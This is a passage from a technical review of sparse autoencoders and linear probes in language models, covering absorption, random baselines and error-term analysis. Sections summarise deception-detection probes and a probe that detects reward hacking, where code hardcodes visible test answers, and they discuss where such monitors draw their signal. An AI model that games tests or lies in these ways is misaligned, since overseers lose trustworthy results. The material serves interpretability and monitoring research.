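Abstract concepts are a harder test because they can look very different from one setting to another. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied one such concept, whether a question is answerable from the information given. They searched Gemma 2's SAEs for the single latents that best detected this on SQuAD, a dataset of passages and questions, and tested them on four other datasets. On held-out SQuAD questions, the best latents were about 80% accurate, and probes on the activation were about 90% accurate.

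Neither the individual latents nor the activation probe transferred reliably. Both did well on equations with missing variables. On questions about celebrities' ages, a few latents worked while the probe did badly. The latents performed poorly on yes-or-no questions about a passage. Combining several latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent on other data.

Heindrich and colleagues then searched for latents using the other datasets. Even at layer 20, where transfer had been worse, they found good latents for the yes-or-no questions, equations and celebrities, but these differed from the latents selected using SQuAD. A poor k-sparse score under distribution shift, like the one in the harmful-intent study, can therefore mean that the selection rule missed better latents. The new latents might be specific to their own datasets, so finding them does not prove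 that any latent represents answerability in general.

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) show a similar failure to transfer for deception probes, but with almost no difference between latents and activations. They trained probes on 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, using Gemma-2-27B and an SAE with 131,072 latents, and tested them on four other kinds of lie. To estimate an upper limit, they also trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the last answer was deceptive. The table gives the AUCs of logistic probes.

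| Kind of lie | Transfer: activation | Transfer: all latents | Upper limit: activation | Upper limit: all latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Hiding the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The similar transfer scores are weak evidence about the SAE, because most are close to guessing and two failed probes will score alike. (An AUC of 0.35 means the probe tends to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies.) The upper limits, from probes whose training data matched the test data, are more informative. Probes on the latents were almost as accurate as probes on the activation, so the SAE had kept most of what a linear probe could use. These probes used all the latents, and the study did not test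 whether a few would have been enough. Moustafa and colleagues also trained probes with AdamW, the optimiser whose default settings reversed the order of x and ε in Hua's experiment, so gaps of a few hundredths may not be reliable.

### Splitting and absorption

Two known failures of SAEs can leave a concept intact in the reconstruction but without a latent of its own. The first is feature splitting, in which several latents divide a concept that a smaller dictionary represents with one. The mammal example is an extreme case of this.

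Chanin and co-authors measured splitting in *A is for Absorption* (2024) using the first letter of a word, a concept with unambiguous labels. They trained k-sparse probes on Gemma Scope latents and measured the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, as the number of latents k increased. For words starting with L, F1 jumped between k = 1 and k = 2, which suggests that the concept was split across two latents. For N, F1 stayed about the same, so one latent was enough. They count a split whenever adding one more latent raises F1 by more than a set threshold. Splitting was more common in sparser SAEs.

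The second failure, feature absorption, is harder to notice. A latent seems to represent a general concept but stays silent on certain examples, because a more specific latent has taken over its role there. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" as a direction u and the word "short" as a direction v, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. On the word "short", the activation is u + v. An SAE can reconstruct this in two ways:

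- It can activate a latent for u and a latent for v, each with strength 1. This uses two latents, with a total strength of 2.
- It can activate a single latent with the direction (u + v)/√2 and a strength of √2. This uses one latent, with a total strength of about 1.41.

Both reconstructions are exact, but training favours the second because it is sparser. The general S latent can stay inactive on "short" if its encoder uses the direction u − v, which gives 1 on other S words and 0 on "short".

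The reconstruction still contains u on every S word, so a probe on x̂ can be perfect. If specific latents have absorbed 30% of the S words and the general latent never fires on other letters, the general latent's AUC is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. The texts that activate it most would all contain S words, so reading them would not reveal the gaps. To find them, a researcher has to check labelled examples on which the latent did not fire.

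In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and co-authors found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs. More generally, how well latents matched the directions found by linear probes depended on an SAE's width and sparsity. Less absorption may partly explain why a higher L0 helped in the 113-task study. But SAEs with a higher L0 also tend to reconstruct activations better, so that result does not show how much of the benefit comes from less absorption.

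Probing x̂ as well would help separate these explanations. If the probe on x̂ performs as well as the probe on x but the k-sparse probe does worse, the SAE has probably spread the concept over many latents or let other latents absorb it. If the probe on x̂ also does badly, the SAE has lost linearly readable information. Kantamneni and colleagues compared x with selected latents but did not probe x̂, so we cannot tell from their results which problem was more common.

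### Random dictionaries

An SAE can also get a good k-sparse score without having learned the concept, because among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any label. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests this with three kinds of partly frozen SAE. One keeps its decoder directions random, another keeps its encoder directions random, and a third lets the decoder move only slightly from its random starting point.

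The main comparison uses the single best latent for tasks such as identifying a profession, a language or a news topic. Random baselines reached an accuracy of 0.69, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs and 0.50 for guessing. In one setting, with an L0 of 225, the version with a random decoder matched the trained SAE at 0.70. Its encoder still learned when each latent should fire, so this version was not entirely random. The random-encoder version, which scored 0.65, is a stricter test because training can adjust only the thresholds at which latents fire and what they add to the reconstruction.

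The size of the dictionary helps explain this. The SAEs for Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions. If all directions were equally likely, the closest of that many random directions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with a given concept, roughly four times the typical overlap. Even this weak match can be enough to predict a label that strongly affects the activation. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the actual overlap may be larger or smaller.

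*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) builds a dictionary for Gemma 3-4B without training an SAE. It takes the directions from the unembedding matrix, which the model uses to turn its final activation into next-token scores. On four datasets, k-sparse probes on this dictionary kept 92–100% of a trained SAE's above-chance accuracy, and matched it at k = 50. Unlike random directions, these were learned by the model itself, but the result still shows that a good score at moderate k does not require an SAE.

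Trained latents may still be meaningful despite these baselines, because an accuracy of about 0.7 is modest and random latents may not come close to the "living room" latent's AUC of 0.999. A researcher who wants to claim that a particular latent exposes the concept should run the same selection on a random dictionary of the same size and report both scores.

### Newer SAE designs

Better SAEs might isolate concepts more cleanly. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 on the 113 tasks, using Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of about 16,000 latents. Newer designs did slightly better on average, but the trend was not statistically significant.

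In 2026, *Shaped SAEs* introduced a design that learns a linear transformation of the activation along with the dictionary. It selects latents by how strongly the transformed activation projects onto their directions, and uses the same directions for reconstruction. On 36 tasks from SAEBench, a suite of SAE tests, it outperformed the other available SAEs of the same size in k-sparse probing. It also outperformed "dense activations", but that probe used only k coordinates of the activation, so it was a much weaker baseline than the full probe on x in the 113-task study.

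On the 113 tasks, the new design was only slightly better than other SAEs. With dictionaries of about 32,000 latents and an L0 of 40, an earlier design called Matryoshka did about as well at layer 12 and better at layer 20. *Beyond SAEs* replaces the SAE with a form of sparse coding designed to find the same directions each time it is trained. Probes on one or five of its latents scored close to those on the best SAEs on the same tasks. More consistent dictionaries would make it easier to check whether a latent found in one training run is a stable feature of the model, even if probe accuracy stays the same.

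## Dividing one probe's score between reconstruction and error term

Training a new probe on each part shows what a linear classifier can find there. It does not show where an existing probe on the activation x gets its score. To find that out, a researcher keeps the probe's weights w and bias b fixed and splits the score of each example:

w · x + b = w · x̂ + w · ε + b

The split is exact and requires no further training. To summarise it over a dataset, let Δ be the mean score on positive examples minus the mean score on negative ones. Then:

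Δ(x) = Δ(x̂) + Δ(ε)

margin share of the reconstruction = Δ(x̂) / Δ(x)

In the redundancy case, where the SAE scaled a coordinate of ±1 by 0.8, probes trained separately on x, x̂ and ε each had an AUC of 1. The fixed probe's class differences are 2 on x, 1.6 on x̂ and 0.4 on ε, so the reconstruction contributes 80% of the margin and the error term 20%.

### Biases, means and scaling

The reconstruction includes the SAE's decoder bias c, which adds the constant w · c to every score on x̂. Suppose this constant is 2. On positive examples, the latents add an average of 0.5 and the error term adds an average of 1.5, while on negative examples both add nothing. The average scores before the probe's own bias are then 4 for positive examples and 2 for negative ones. The reconstruction supplies 62.5% of the average positive score (2.5 of 4) but only 25% of the difference between the classes (0.5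 of 2). The 25% figure is more useful because a constant cannot help a probe tell the classes apart.

Constants matter when someone applies the original cut-off to the reconstruction. With b = −3, the average scores on x are +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. On x̂ they are −0.5 and −1, so the probe would classify a typical positive example as negative, even though its AUC on x̂ could still be perfect.

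If the probe standardises its input, dividing each weight by the standard deviation of its coordinate gives the equivalent weights on the raw activation. If x̂ and ε were standardised by their own standard deviations instead, their scores would no longer add up to the probe's score. If the probe subtracts a mean activation, the researcher should subtract the mean reconstruction from x̂ and the mean error term from ε, with both means computed on the same examples as the mean activation. The SAE should still receive the uncentred activation, since it learned to reconstruct uncentred inputs.

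Running w itself through the SAE is not a valid way to decompose it. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) tested this on steering vectors, directions that researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour. The five most active latents were the same for each vector and for an input of all zeros, so they reflected the encoder's bias. About half of the 100 most important latents needed negative weights, which these SAEs cannot produce.

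A margin share can be negative or exceed 100%, because the contributions of the reconstruction and the error term can have opposite signs. In the first toy case, the ReLU SAE returned 1.84 for a coordinate whose true value was 1, which gives shares of 184% for the reconstruction and −84% for the error term. Shares also become unstable when Δ(x) is close to zero. In the XOR case, Δ(x) is exactly zero for every choice of weights, so the share is undefined even though a new probe on ε would be perfect. It is therefore best to report the raw differences as well as the percentages.

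### A code probe with 74% of its score in the error term

In September 2026, Tiwari and colleagues reported this kind of split for a probe that detects reward hacking (here, passing a programming test without solving the problem). Taufeeque and co-authors had released the probe, which works on activations from layer 20 of Qwen3-8B. The test examples were correct programs and programs that hardcode the answers to the visible tests but fail hidden ones.

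| Vector | Probe margin | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Activation x | 3.84 | 100% |
| Reconstruction x̂ | 1.00 | 26% |
| Error term ε | 2.84 | 74% |

Tiwari and colleagues then removed the contributions of selected latents and counted how often the probe's prediction changed. Removing the top 50 latents chosen by a learned mask flipped 32.7% of predictions made on the reconstruction but only 2.1% of those made on the activation. The flip rate on the activation peaked at 4.5% with 100 latents removed and returned to about 2% with more. Removing the latents whose decoder directions aligned best with w flipped about a third of predictions on the reconstruction and almost none on the activation.

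This gap follows from the split. Removing a set of latents lowers the scores on x̂ and x by the same amount, the sum of fᵢ(w · dᵢ) over the set. Suppose a program has the scores in the table, the cut-off is zero, and the removed latents contributed 1.5. (They can contribute more than the whole reconstruction if other latents lower the score.) The prediction on x̂ flips because its score falls from 1.00 to −0.50, while the prediction on x stays the same because its score only falls from 3.84 to 2.34.

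The 26% figure is harder to interpret because Tiwari and colleagues do not state whether the margins are average scores or differences between the classes. If the margins are averages, the decoder bias may account for some of the reconstruction's margin of 1.00. Tiwari and colleagues also do not report this SAE's explained variance on the code examples, so it is unclear whether the SAE reconstructs these activations poorly in general or misses this direction in particular.

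The SAE's training is one possible cause. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes the Qwen Team's SAEs for this model, which have about 64,000 latents, with 50 or 100 active at a time. The team trained them on the base model's activations on pretraining data. The probe uses the post-trained model's activations on programs that cheat a test, and such programs are probably rare in pretraining data. An L1 penalty cannot be the cause, because these SAEs use the TopK rule instead.

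The 2024 post *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* found that an SAE's training text can matter a great deal for a particular direction. It studied the refusal direction in Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, which is the mean activation on harmful instructions minus the mean on harmless ones. Call this difference r, and let r̂ be the same difference computed from reconstructions. For a probe with weights r, the margin share is:

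(r · r̂) / ‖r‖²

The post measured the closely related cosine similarity between r and r̂, along with the relative squared error. An SAE trained on chat data did clearly better on both than one trained on web text, although it explained only slightly more of the variance on chat data (81% against 75%). An SAE trained on the base model with chat data also had a higher cosine similarity than one trained on the chat model with web text. This suggests that training an SAE on relevant programs may raise the code probe's share even if the activations still come from the base model, but nobody has tested this.

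### Margin share is not accuracy

A class difference says nothing about how much the scores vary within each class. Suppose the reconstruction contributes a difference of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the error term a difference of 3 with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, then:

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where d is the class difference divided by the standard deviation and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The last row of the table assumes that the two parts vary independently within each class.

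| Score | Class difference | Standard deviation | Margin share | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w · x̂ | 1 | 0.2 | 25% | 0.9998 |
| w · ε | 3 | 1.5 | 75% | 0.92 |
| w · x | 4 | 1.51 | 100% | 0.97 |

The reconstruction has the smaller share but separates the classes much better than the error term. It also separates them better than the full score does, because the error term adds more noise than useful signal. Tiwari and colleagues report no AUC for the code probe on either part, so the reconstruction may rank the programs well despite its 26% share.

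The parts may also share noise that cancels in the sum. In the earlier example, the activation is (y + n, n), and the ideal weights (1, −1) cancel the noise n and leave the label y. Suppose the SAE keeps the first coordinate and sets the second to zero. The score on x̂ is then y + n and the score on ε is −n. The reconstruction's margin share is 100% and the error term's is 0%, yet the AUC falls from 1 on x to 0.76 on x̂. The error term cannot predict the label by itself, but adding its score to the reconstruction's removes the noise.

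### The truth probe and the model's answers

Tiwari and colleagues use a different probe, model and SAE in their main experiments. They measure changes in the model's own answers, whereas the 32.7% and 2.1% for the code probe are changes in the probe's predictions.

The task comes from *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025). A model reads a factual statement and answers "True" or "False" under a truthful, neutral or deceptive instruction. Tiwari and colleagues used only the deceptive instruction, which tells the model to assess the statement incorrectly. They ran Gemma-2-9B-Instruct on six sets of statements about subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols, and on negated versions of each set. They took activations from the final prompt token at layer 20 and used a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents.

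For the probe, they used a method called TTPD (training of truth and polarity direction), which Bürger and co-authors introduced in 2024. It fits each activation as:

x ≈ μ + τt_G + τpt_P

Here μ is the mean activation of the statement's dataset, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction t_G captures the part of the truth signal shared by affirmative and negated statements, and t_P captures the part that reverses under negation. The probe uses t_G alone as its weights and had an AUC of 0.98.

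The analysis had three further stages:

1. **Rank latents by the probe.** Each latent's alignment score is |w · dᵢ|, which ignores how strongly the latent fires.
2. **Rank latents by the model.** The behaviour score is the logit (score before conversion to a probability) for "True" minus the logit for "False". Each latent's rank depends on the average size of this score's gradient with respect to the latent's strength.
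3. **Remove latents and rerun the model.** The researchers subtracted the selected latents' contributions from x, which left the error term in place, and counted how many answers changed.

The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 latents and 22 of their top 200, though this was still more than the 0.02 and 2.4 or so expected by chance. Removing 16 latents near the top of both rankings flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing an equally sized set that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing a random set flipped 1%. As more shared latents were removed, the effect peaked at 31% with 96 latents, then fell to 10% with all 126, because the lowest-ranked ones pushed the answer the other way. Every output remained a valid "True" or "False".

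The next table compares sets of 16 latents, with results averaged over five seeds. The mask is a set of learned weights that selects the latents needed to reproduce the probe's score, so the selection depends on how strongly they fire.

| Latents removed | Model answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the mask | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared by both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
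| Top 16 by alignment with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Top 16 by gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the whole direction t_G flipped 18.1% of answers, so the probe had found a direction that affects the model's output. The mask used only the probe and the latents' activations, and it flipped almost as many answers. These results are good evidence against choosing latents by alignment alone, but not against using a probe to find latents that matter. Alignment alone ignores how much a latent's average strength differs between the classes. A latent with an alignment of 2 and a difference of 0.01 adds 0.02 to the class difference, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and a difference of 2 adds 0.6.

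Shared latents also have a smaller advantage over probe-only latents in the robustness checks. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked latents on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, removing shared latents flipped 12.2% of answers, while removing probe-only latents flipped 8.5%.

Removing the shared latents also did not make the model more honest. On 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way, while accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Tiwari and colleagues take the consistent direction as a sign that these latents control the output. But the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, so far more "True" answers could flip. The flip rates were 12% for "True" answers and 4% for "False" ones, a real imbalance but much smaller than 86 to 4.

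Tiwari and colleagues report no margin share for the truth probe. They report a mean cosine similarity of 0.89 between the reconstructions and the activations and a normalised squared error of 0.21, but a reconstruction can score well on these measures, as on explained variance, and still lose one direction. The mask results are more reassuring, since removing 16 latents changed the probe's score on the full activation by about 40%. The causal results don't depend on the margin share, because the model ran on the full activation minus the selected latents.

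### The share depends on the probe

Two equally accurate probes can divide their scores differently between the reconstruction and the error term. Tiwari and colleagues left out logistic regression probes for a related reason. The latents with the largest weights changed with the strength of the penalty, even though the probes' training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%. A probe with a mild penalty shared 23 of the unpenalised probe's top 30 latents, and one with a strong penalty shared only 4.

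A logistic probe also gives weight to directions that only help cancel noise, as in the (y + n, n) example. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compared the weights of 150 probes with a direction almost identical to the difference between the two class means. The median cosine similarity was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The weights also changed more with the training data than the difference in means did. Among five versions of each probe trained on different questions, the least similar pair had a median cosine of 0.82 in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the difference in means.

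A margin share for a logistic probe therefore describes that probe and may not describe the concept in general. Calculating the share for the difference in means as well takes little compute. If the two shares differ, the logistic probe probably relies on noise cancellation, or on a direction that it would learn from only some training sets.

### When fixed and retrained probes disagree

A fixed probe tests how an existing classifier would perform on reconstructions. Retraining the probe on the reconstruction or the error term, as in *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* and the harmful-intent study by Smith and colleagues, tests whether any linear classifier could recover the label from that part.

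In an extreme case, the activation is (y, 0) and the SAE returns (0, y). A fixed probe with weights (1, 0) scores zero on every reconstruction, so the error term has a margin share of 100%. A new probe trained on x̂ is perfect because the SAE has only moved the concept to another coordinate. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* proves more generally that retrained ridge regression probes give identical predictions on x and x̂, for every label, whenever the reconstructions are a rotation of the activations. The original model's later layers are not retrained, so the reconstruction would still be the wrong input for them.

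Ordinary SAEs should not rotate activations this way, because their training penalises the distance between x and x̂. But the two tests still disagree in smaller ways. The same paper trained SAEs on GPT-2 small to preserve the predictions of retrained probes. This reduced the distortion of those predictions by 10.6–11.4% with almost no change in reconstruction error. Yet when the unchanged model ran on the reconstructions, it did worse at completing sentences with the right person's name.

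The table gives the most likely reading of each combination for a probe that works well on x.

| Margin share of x̂ | AUC of a new probe on x̂ | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The reconstruction preserves the concept and most of the existing probe's class difference. |
| Low | High | The reconstruction preserves the concept, but the existing probe mostly uses the error term. |
| High | Low | The reconstruction keeps the class difference but lacks something the probe needs to cancel noise. |
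| Low | Low | The SAE has lost most of the linearly readable information. |

A low share for one probe is weak evidence of lost information, as the deception probes of Moustafa and colleagues show. Those probes did almost as well on all the latents as on the activation when their training data matched the test data. That result comes from a different model and task, so it does not show which row the code probe belongs in. Training a new probe on the reconstructions of the same programs would show that.

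A study that uses both methods should report the following on the same held-out examples:

- the class differences on x, x̂ and ε, with the margin shares and a bootstrap interval (from recalculating the shares on resampled examples);
- the standard deviation of each part's score within the classes, and the correlation between the two parts;
- the AUC of the fixed probe on each part;
- the AUC of a new probe on each part, tuned separately.

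It also helps to calculate the shares of several other probes at the same layer. A share of 26% would point to a problem with that probe's concept if the other probes had shares near 90%, and to a problem with the SAE if they were all near 26%.

### How much of a probe its latents explain

Researchers often explain a probe by listing the latents that contribute most to its score. Such a list can cover only the reconstruction's part. For a set S of latents, the share of the probe's class difference that the list accounts for is:

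coverage = Σ (w · dᵢ)Δfᵢ / Δ(x), summed over the latents in S

where Δfᵢ is the difference in latent i's mean strength between the classes. If the code probe's 26% is a share of the class difference, a list that accounts for 80% of the reconstruction's part would cover only 21% of the total. The latents on it could all have clear and relevant descriptions, and someone who tested the list on reconstructions would see many predictions flip. The deployed probe, which works on the full activation, would hardly change. Tiwari and colleagues therefore advise checking that the SAE preserves a probe's signal before drawing causal conclusions from its latents.

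A complete explanation would include the error term alongside the latents, as circuit analyses do with their error nodes. If a new probe trained on x̂ performs nearly as well as the original, a team that needs an explanation could also deploy the new probe, since none of its score would come from the error term.

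## Finding out what the error term consists of

The reward-hacking probe that Tiwari and colleagues examined drew 74% of its margin from the error term. Knowing this share is not enough to decide what to do about it, because a probe on ε can succeed for at least five reasons:

- The dictionary has no latent for the concept. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, recall an example from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could name every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of them.
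- The dictionary has a suitable latent, but its strength is too low or it fails to fire on some examples.
- The information is present on most tokens, or varies along a curve or surface, so a few sparse directions describe it poorly.
- The concept is a combination of simpler ones, like the XORs that Hua probed.
- The SAE has introduced a pattern of its own that happens to match the label.

A larger dictionary would help if the concept is missing, but it might do nothing about a pattern that the SAE introduces.

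### Splitting the error term with a linear map

The main method for separating these explanations comes from Engels and colleagues, who released it in October 2024 and published it in 2025. They asked how much of the error term a linear function of the activation can predict, using SAEs from the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run 300 passages of 1,024 tokens through the model. Discard the first 200 tokens of each passage, since SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily, and save x and ε for the rest. This gives about 247,000 tokens.
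2. On 150,000 of them, use least squares to find the matrix B and offset b₀ that best predict ε from x.
3. On the other 97,000, measure R², the share of the variance in ε that the prediction reproduces, averaged over coordinates.
4. Repeat for SAEs with different widths and L0.

The fitted map divides the error term into two parts:

linearly predictable error = Bx + b₀

nonlinear error = ε − (Bx + b₀)

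Engels and colleagues describe about half of the error vector as linearly predictable, but R² ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs. A separate regression predicted only the error vector's squared length, with an R² of 70–95%. The length is easier to predict because it is a single number. Predicting it shows which tokens the SAE will reconstruct badly, but not which directions it will miss.

B does more than undo uniform shrinkage. The Gemma Scope reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations, and if every latent were too weak by the same fraction, the predicted error would point in the same direction as x. The cosine similarity between the predicted error and x was only about 0.5. However, some latents could shrink more than others, and B would capture part of that uneven shrinkage too.

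The two parts behaved differently as the SAEs widened. The nonlinear error's share of the activation's variance is roughly:

(1 − explained variance) × (1 − R²)

Suppose a small SAE leaves 20% of the variance unexplained, and a linear prediction of its error has an R² of 0.50. The nonlinear error is then 10% of the variance. If a wider SAE leaves 14% unexplained and R² falls to 0.29, the nonlinear error is still about 10%, so the improvement comes from a reduction in the linearly predictable part. Engels and colleagues found this pattern in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B at fixed L0. In other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat with width, although there were few SAEs to compare. Raising L0 also reduced the nonlinear error.

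### The model of activations behind the split

To interpret the two parts, Engels and colleagues assume that an activation is a sparse sum of concept directions plus a dense component that no small set of directions can describe:

x = Σ sᵢuᵢ + dense(x)

Here uᵢ is the direction of concept i and sᵢ its strength, which is zero on most tokens. Suppose the SAE learns only the most common concepts, and gives strength ŝᵢ and direction ûᵢ instead of the correct ones. The error term is then:

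ε = dense(x) + Σ (sᵢuᵢ − ŝᵢûᵢ) over learned concepts + Σ sᵢuᵢ over missing concepts

The middle term is error that the SAE introduces. If the missing concepts and the dense component lie in a subspace perpendicular to the learned concepts, a linear map can recover them exactly from x. The introduced error depends on which latents fire, so Engels and colleagues assume that no linear map can predict it. Under these assumptions, the linearly predictable error consists of missing concepts and dense structure, and the nonlinear error comes from the SAE. Uniform shrinkage is an exception, because a latent that always gives 80% of the correct strength leaves an error that is linear in that strength.

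They checked this on semi-artificial data. They treated an SAE's reconstructions as if they were activations, which gave them a known list of concepts, and passed them through the SAE again with some latents switched off. They added noise to the input to stand for dense structure and noise to the output to stand for introduced error. The estimated amount of dense structure correlated at 0.98 with the input noise, and the estimated introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the output noise.

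The method failed a second check, in which the activations were sums of random directions, with 100,000 directions in 4,000 dimensions and about 100 active at once. Engels and colleagues simulated an SAE by leaving some directions out of the reconstruction. Even with no noise, when ε contained only missing concepts, the method detected nonlinear error. It detected the most when an intermediate number of directions was missing.

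A short calculation reproduces this shape. If missing concepts contribute a share p of the activation's variance, and missing and learned concepts both spread evenly over all directions, then the best linear prediction of the missing part from the activation x is px. This leaves a share p(1 − p) of the activation's variance unexplained, which peaks at p = 0.5. The R² for the error term is p. An SAE that missed 20% of the variance would therefore have an R² of 0.20 and a nonlinear error of 16%. That error would come from superposition alone, since ε would consist entirely of concepts with their own directions.

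If the error were spread evenly across directions, R² would be 0.5 only if the SAE missed half of the activation's variance. Engels and colleagues studied an SAE with about 16,000 latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and found that about half of its error was linearly predictable and half was nonlinear. If that SAE missed less than half of the variance, its error must be concentrated in directions that it covers poorly, as their model requires. But some of what they call nonlinear error could still consist of unlearned concepts that overlap with learned ones.

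### Four tests of the nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues ran four tests that distinguish the two parts:

1. **Predicting the length.** If a vector is a sum of perpendicular directions, each with a fixed strength when active, its squared length is the sum of the active sᵢ². The vector a = Σ sᵢuᵢ gives exactly this sum as a · x, so the squared length is linear in x. The match is looser when strengths vary or directions overlap. In practice, x could predict its own squared length almost perfectly. It predicted the squared length of the linearly predictable error better than that of the nonlinear error, which suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer missing concepts.
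2. **Training a new SAE on each part.** They used the layer 20 SAE with the equal split. A new SAE left 54% of the variance unexplained on the linearly predictable error and 59% on the nonlinear error.
3. **Interpreting the new latents.** Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each latent from examples, then used the explanation to predict whether the latent would fire on other texts. The latents from the linearly predictable error scored about 5 percentage points higher.
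4. **Predicting the errors of larger SAEs.** A small SAE's error on a token predicts a larger SAE's error on the same token well. Adding the length of the small SAE's nonlinear error reduced the unexplained variance in this prediction by up to 5%. This fits the idea that widening the dictionary leaves the nonlinear error in place.

All four results support the same conclusion, but the second and third differ by only about 5 points and come from one original SAE. A new SAE could still explain 41% of the nonlinear error, with latents almost as interpretable as the others, which is hard to reconcile with that error being pure distortion. Part of the explanation may be that the nonlinear error follows from which latents fired in the first SAE, since a linear map from x̂ predicted 50% of it. The nonlinear error also affects the model's output roughly in proportion to its size.

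Engels and colleagues also tested whether the encoder was choosing the wrong latents. They kept the decoder fixed and searched for a better set of latents of the same size for each token. The total unexplained variance fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear error barely changed. Barin-Pacela and colleagues got a similar result when they replaced the encoder on synthetic data.

### Recovering missing concepts with a second SAE

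If the error term contains concepts that the first SAE missed, another SAE should be able to learn them. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) built SAE Boost around this idea in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*. They freeze an existing SAE and train a second one on texts from a specialised domain. The second SAE takes the activation x as input and learns to predict the first SAE's error term. At test time, they add the two SAEs' outputs.

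The second SAE had 1,024 latents. About 5 were active per token, compared with about 50 in the first SAE. It had no decoder bias, so it added nothing when none of its latents fired. Koriagin and colleagues trained one for each of three domains, on a billion tokens each, using layer 24 of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The last column of the table shows the share of the first SAE's unexplained variance that the second removed.

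| Texts | Model | Explained variance, first SAE | With second SAE | Unexplained variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Qwen | 0.571 | 0.716 | 34% |
| Chemistry | Llama | 0.551 | 0.702 | 34% |
| Russian | Qwen | 0.455 | 0.725 | 50% |
| Russian | Llama | 0.657 | 0.713 | 16% |
| UN debates | Qwen | 0.693 | 0.774 | 26% |
| UN debates | Llama | 0.668 | 0.756 | 27% |

On general text, the second SAE changed explained variance by less than 1%, so it had learned something specific to its domain. On UN debates, its decoder directions were also less similar to the original dictionary's than the directions produced by two other methods of adding latents. This suggests that the error term contained concepts missing from the original dictionary, rather than badly scaled copies of concepts already in it.

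Koriagin and colleagues matched the second SAE's explained variance on UN debates, 0.774, without using the error term as the target. They added 1,024 randomly initialised latents to the Qwen SAE and trained only those, with slightly more latents active as a result. The gain therefore seems to come from giving the SAE spare latents and relevant text. The second SAE also left a good deal of variance unexplained. Fine-tuning the whole original SAE raised explained variance on UN debates to 0.850, but lowered it on general text from 0.719 to 0.515.

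These all measure reconstruction, so they do not show that any labelled concept became easier to decode. Because the second encoder takes x as input, its success shows that a sparse code computed from x can predict part of ε. A probe given only ε might not detect the same concepts.

### SAEs trained only on clinical text

O'Neill and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs from scratch on medical text alone, using layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The dataset contained about 195,000 medical questions and answers, or roughly 50 million tokens. Their SAEs explained 15–20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope SAEs at the same L0. The clearest latents included ones for infectious mononucleosis and femur fractures, while the examples listed for Gemma Scope included latents for the word "often" and for "a" and "an".

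O'Neill and colleagues then repeated the linear split on Gemma-2-9B. Both the error vector and its length were less linearly predictable for the clinical SAEs, as we would expect if those SAEs had learned concepts that the general ones missed. But they report that nonlinear error made up a higher share of the activation's variance in the clinical SAEs, and also describe the nonlinear remainder as smaller, which cannot both be true on the same activations. If the first statement is right, the total error fell because the linearly predictable part shrank by more than the nonlinear part grew, and narrowing the domain may have increased distortion.

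The Gemma Scope SAEs were also at a disadvantage on clinical text because they were trained on general text. The comparison supports the claim that SAEs miss specialised concepts, but it does not show that narrow SAEs miss fewer concepts overall.

### Why squared error favours some concepts

Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, give a formula for why training would pass over a narrow concept. They wanted to remove what a model knows about one person, and found that ordinary SAE latents were not selective enough. Their argument writes the activation as a sum of parts mⱼ, one for each concept. The energy Eⱼ of a concept is the average squared length of its part, and Cⱼ is the fraction of this energy that the SAE captures. The average squared error is then:

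Σ Eⱼ(1 − Cⱼ)

Capturing one more percentage point of a concept with energy 100 reduces the loss as much as capturing all of a concept with energy 1. A concept can have low energy because it is rare, because it moves the activation only slightly, or both.

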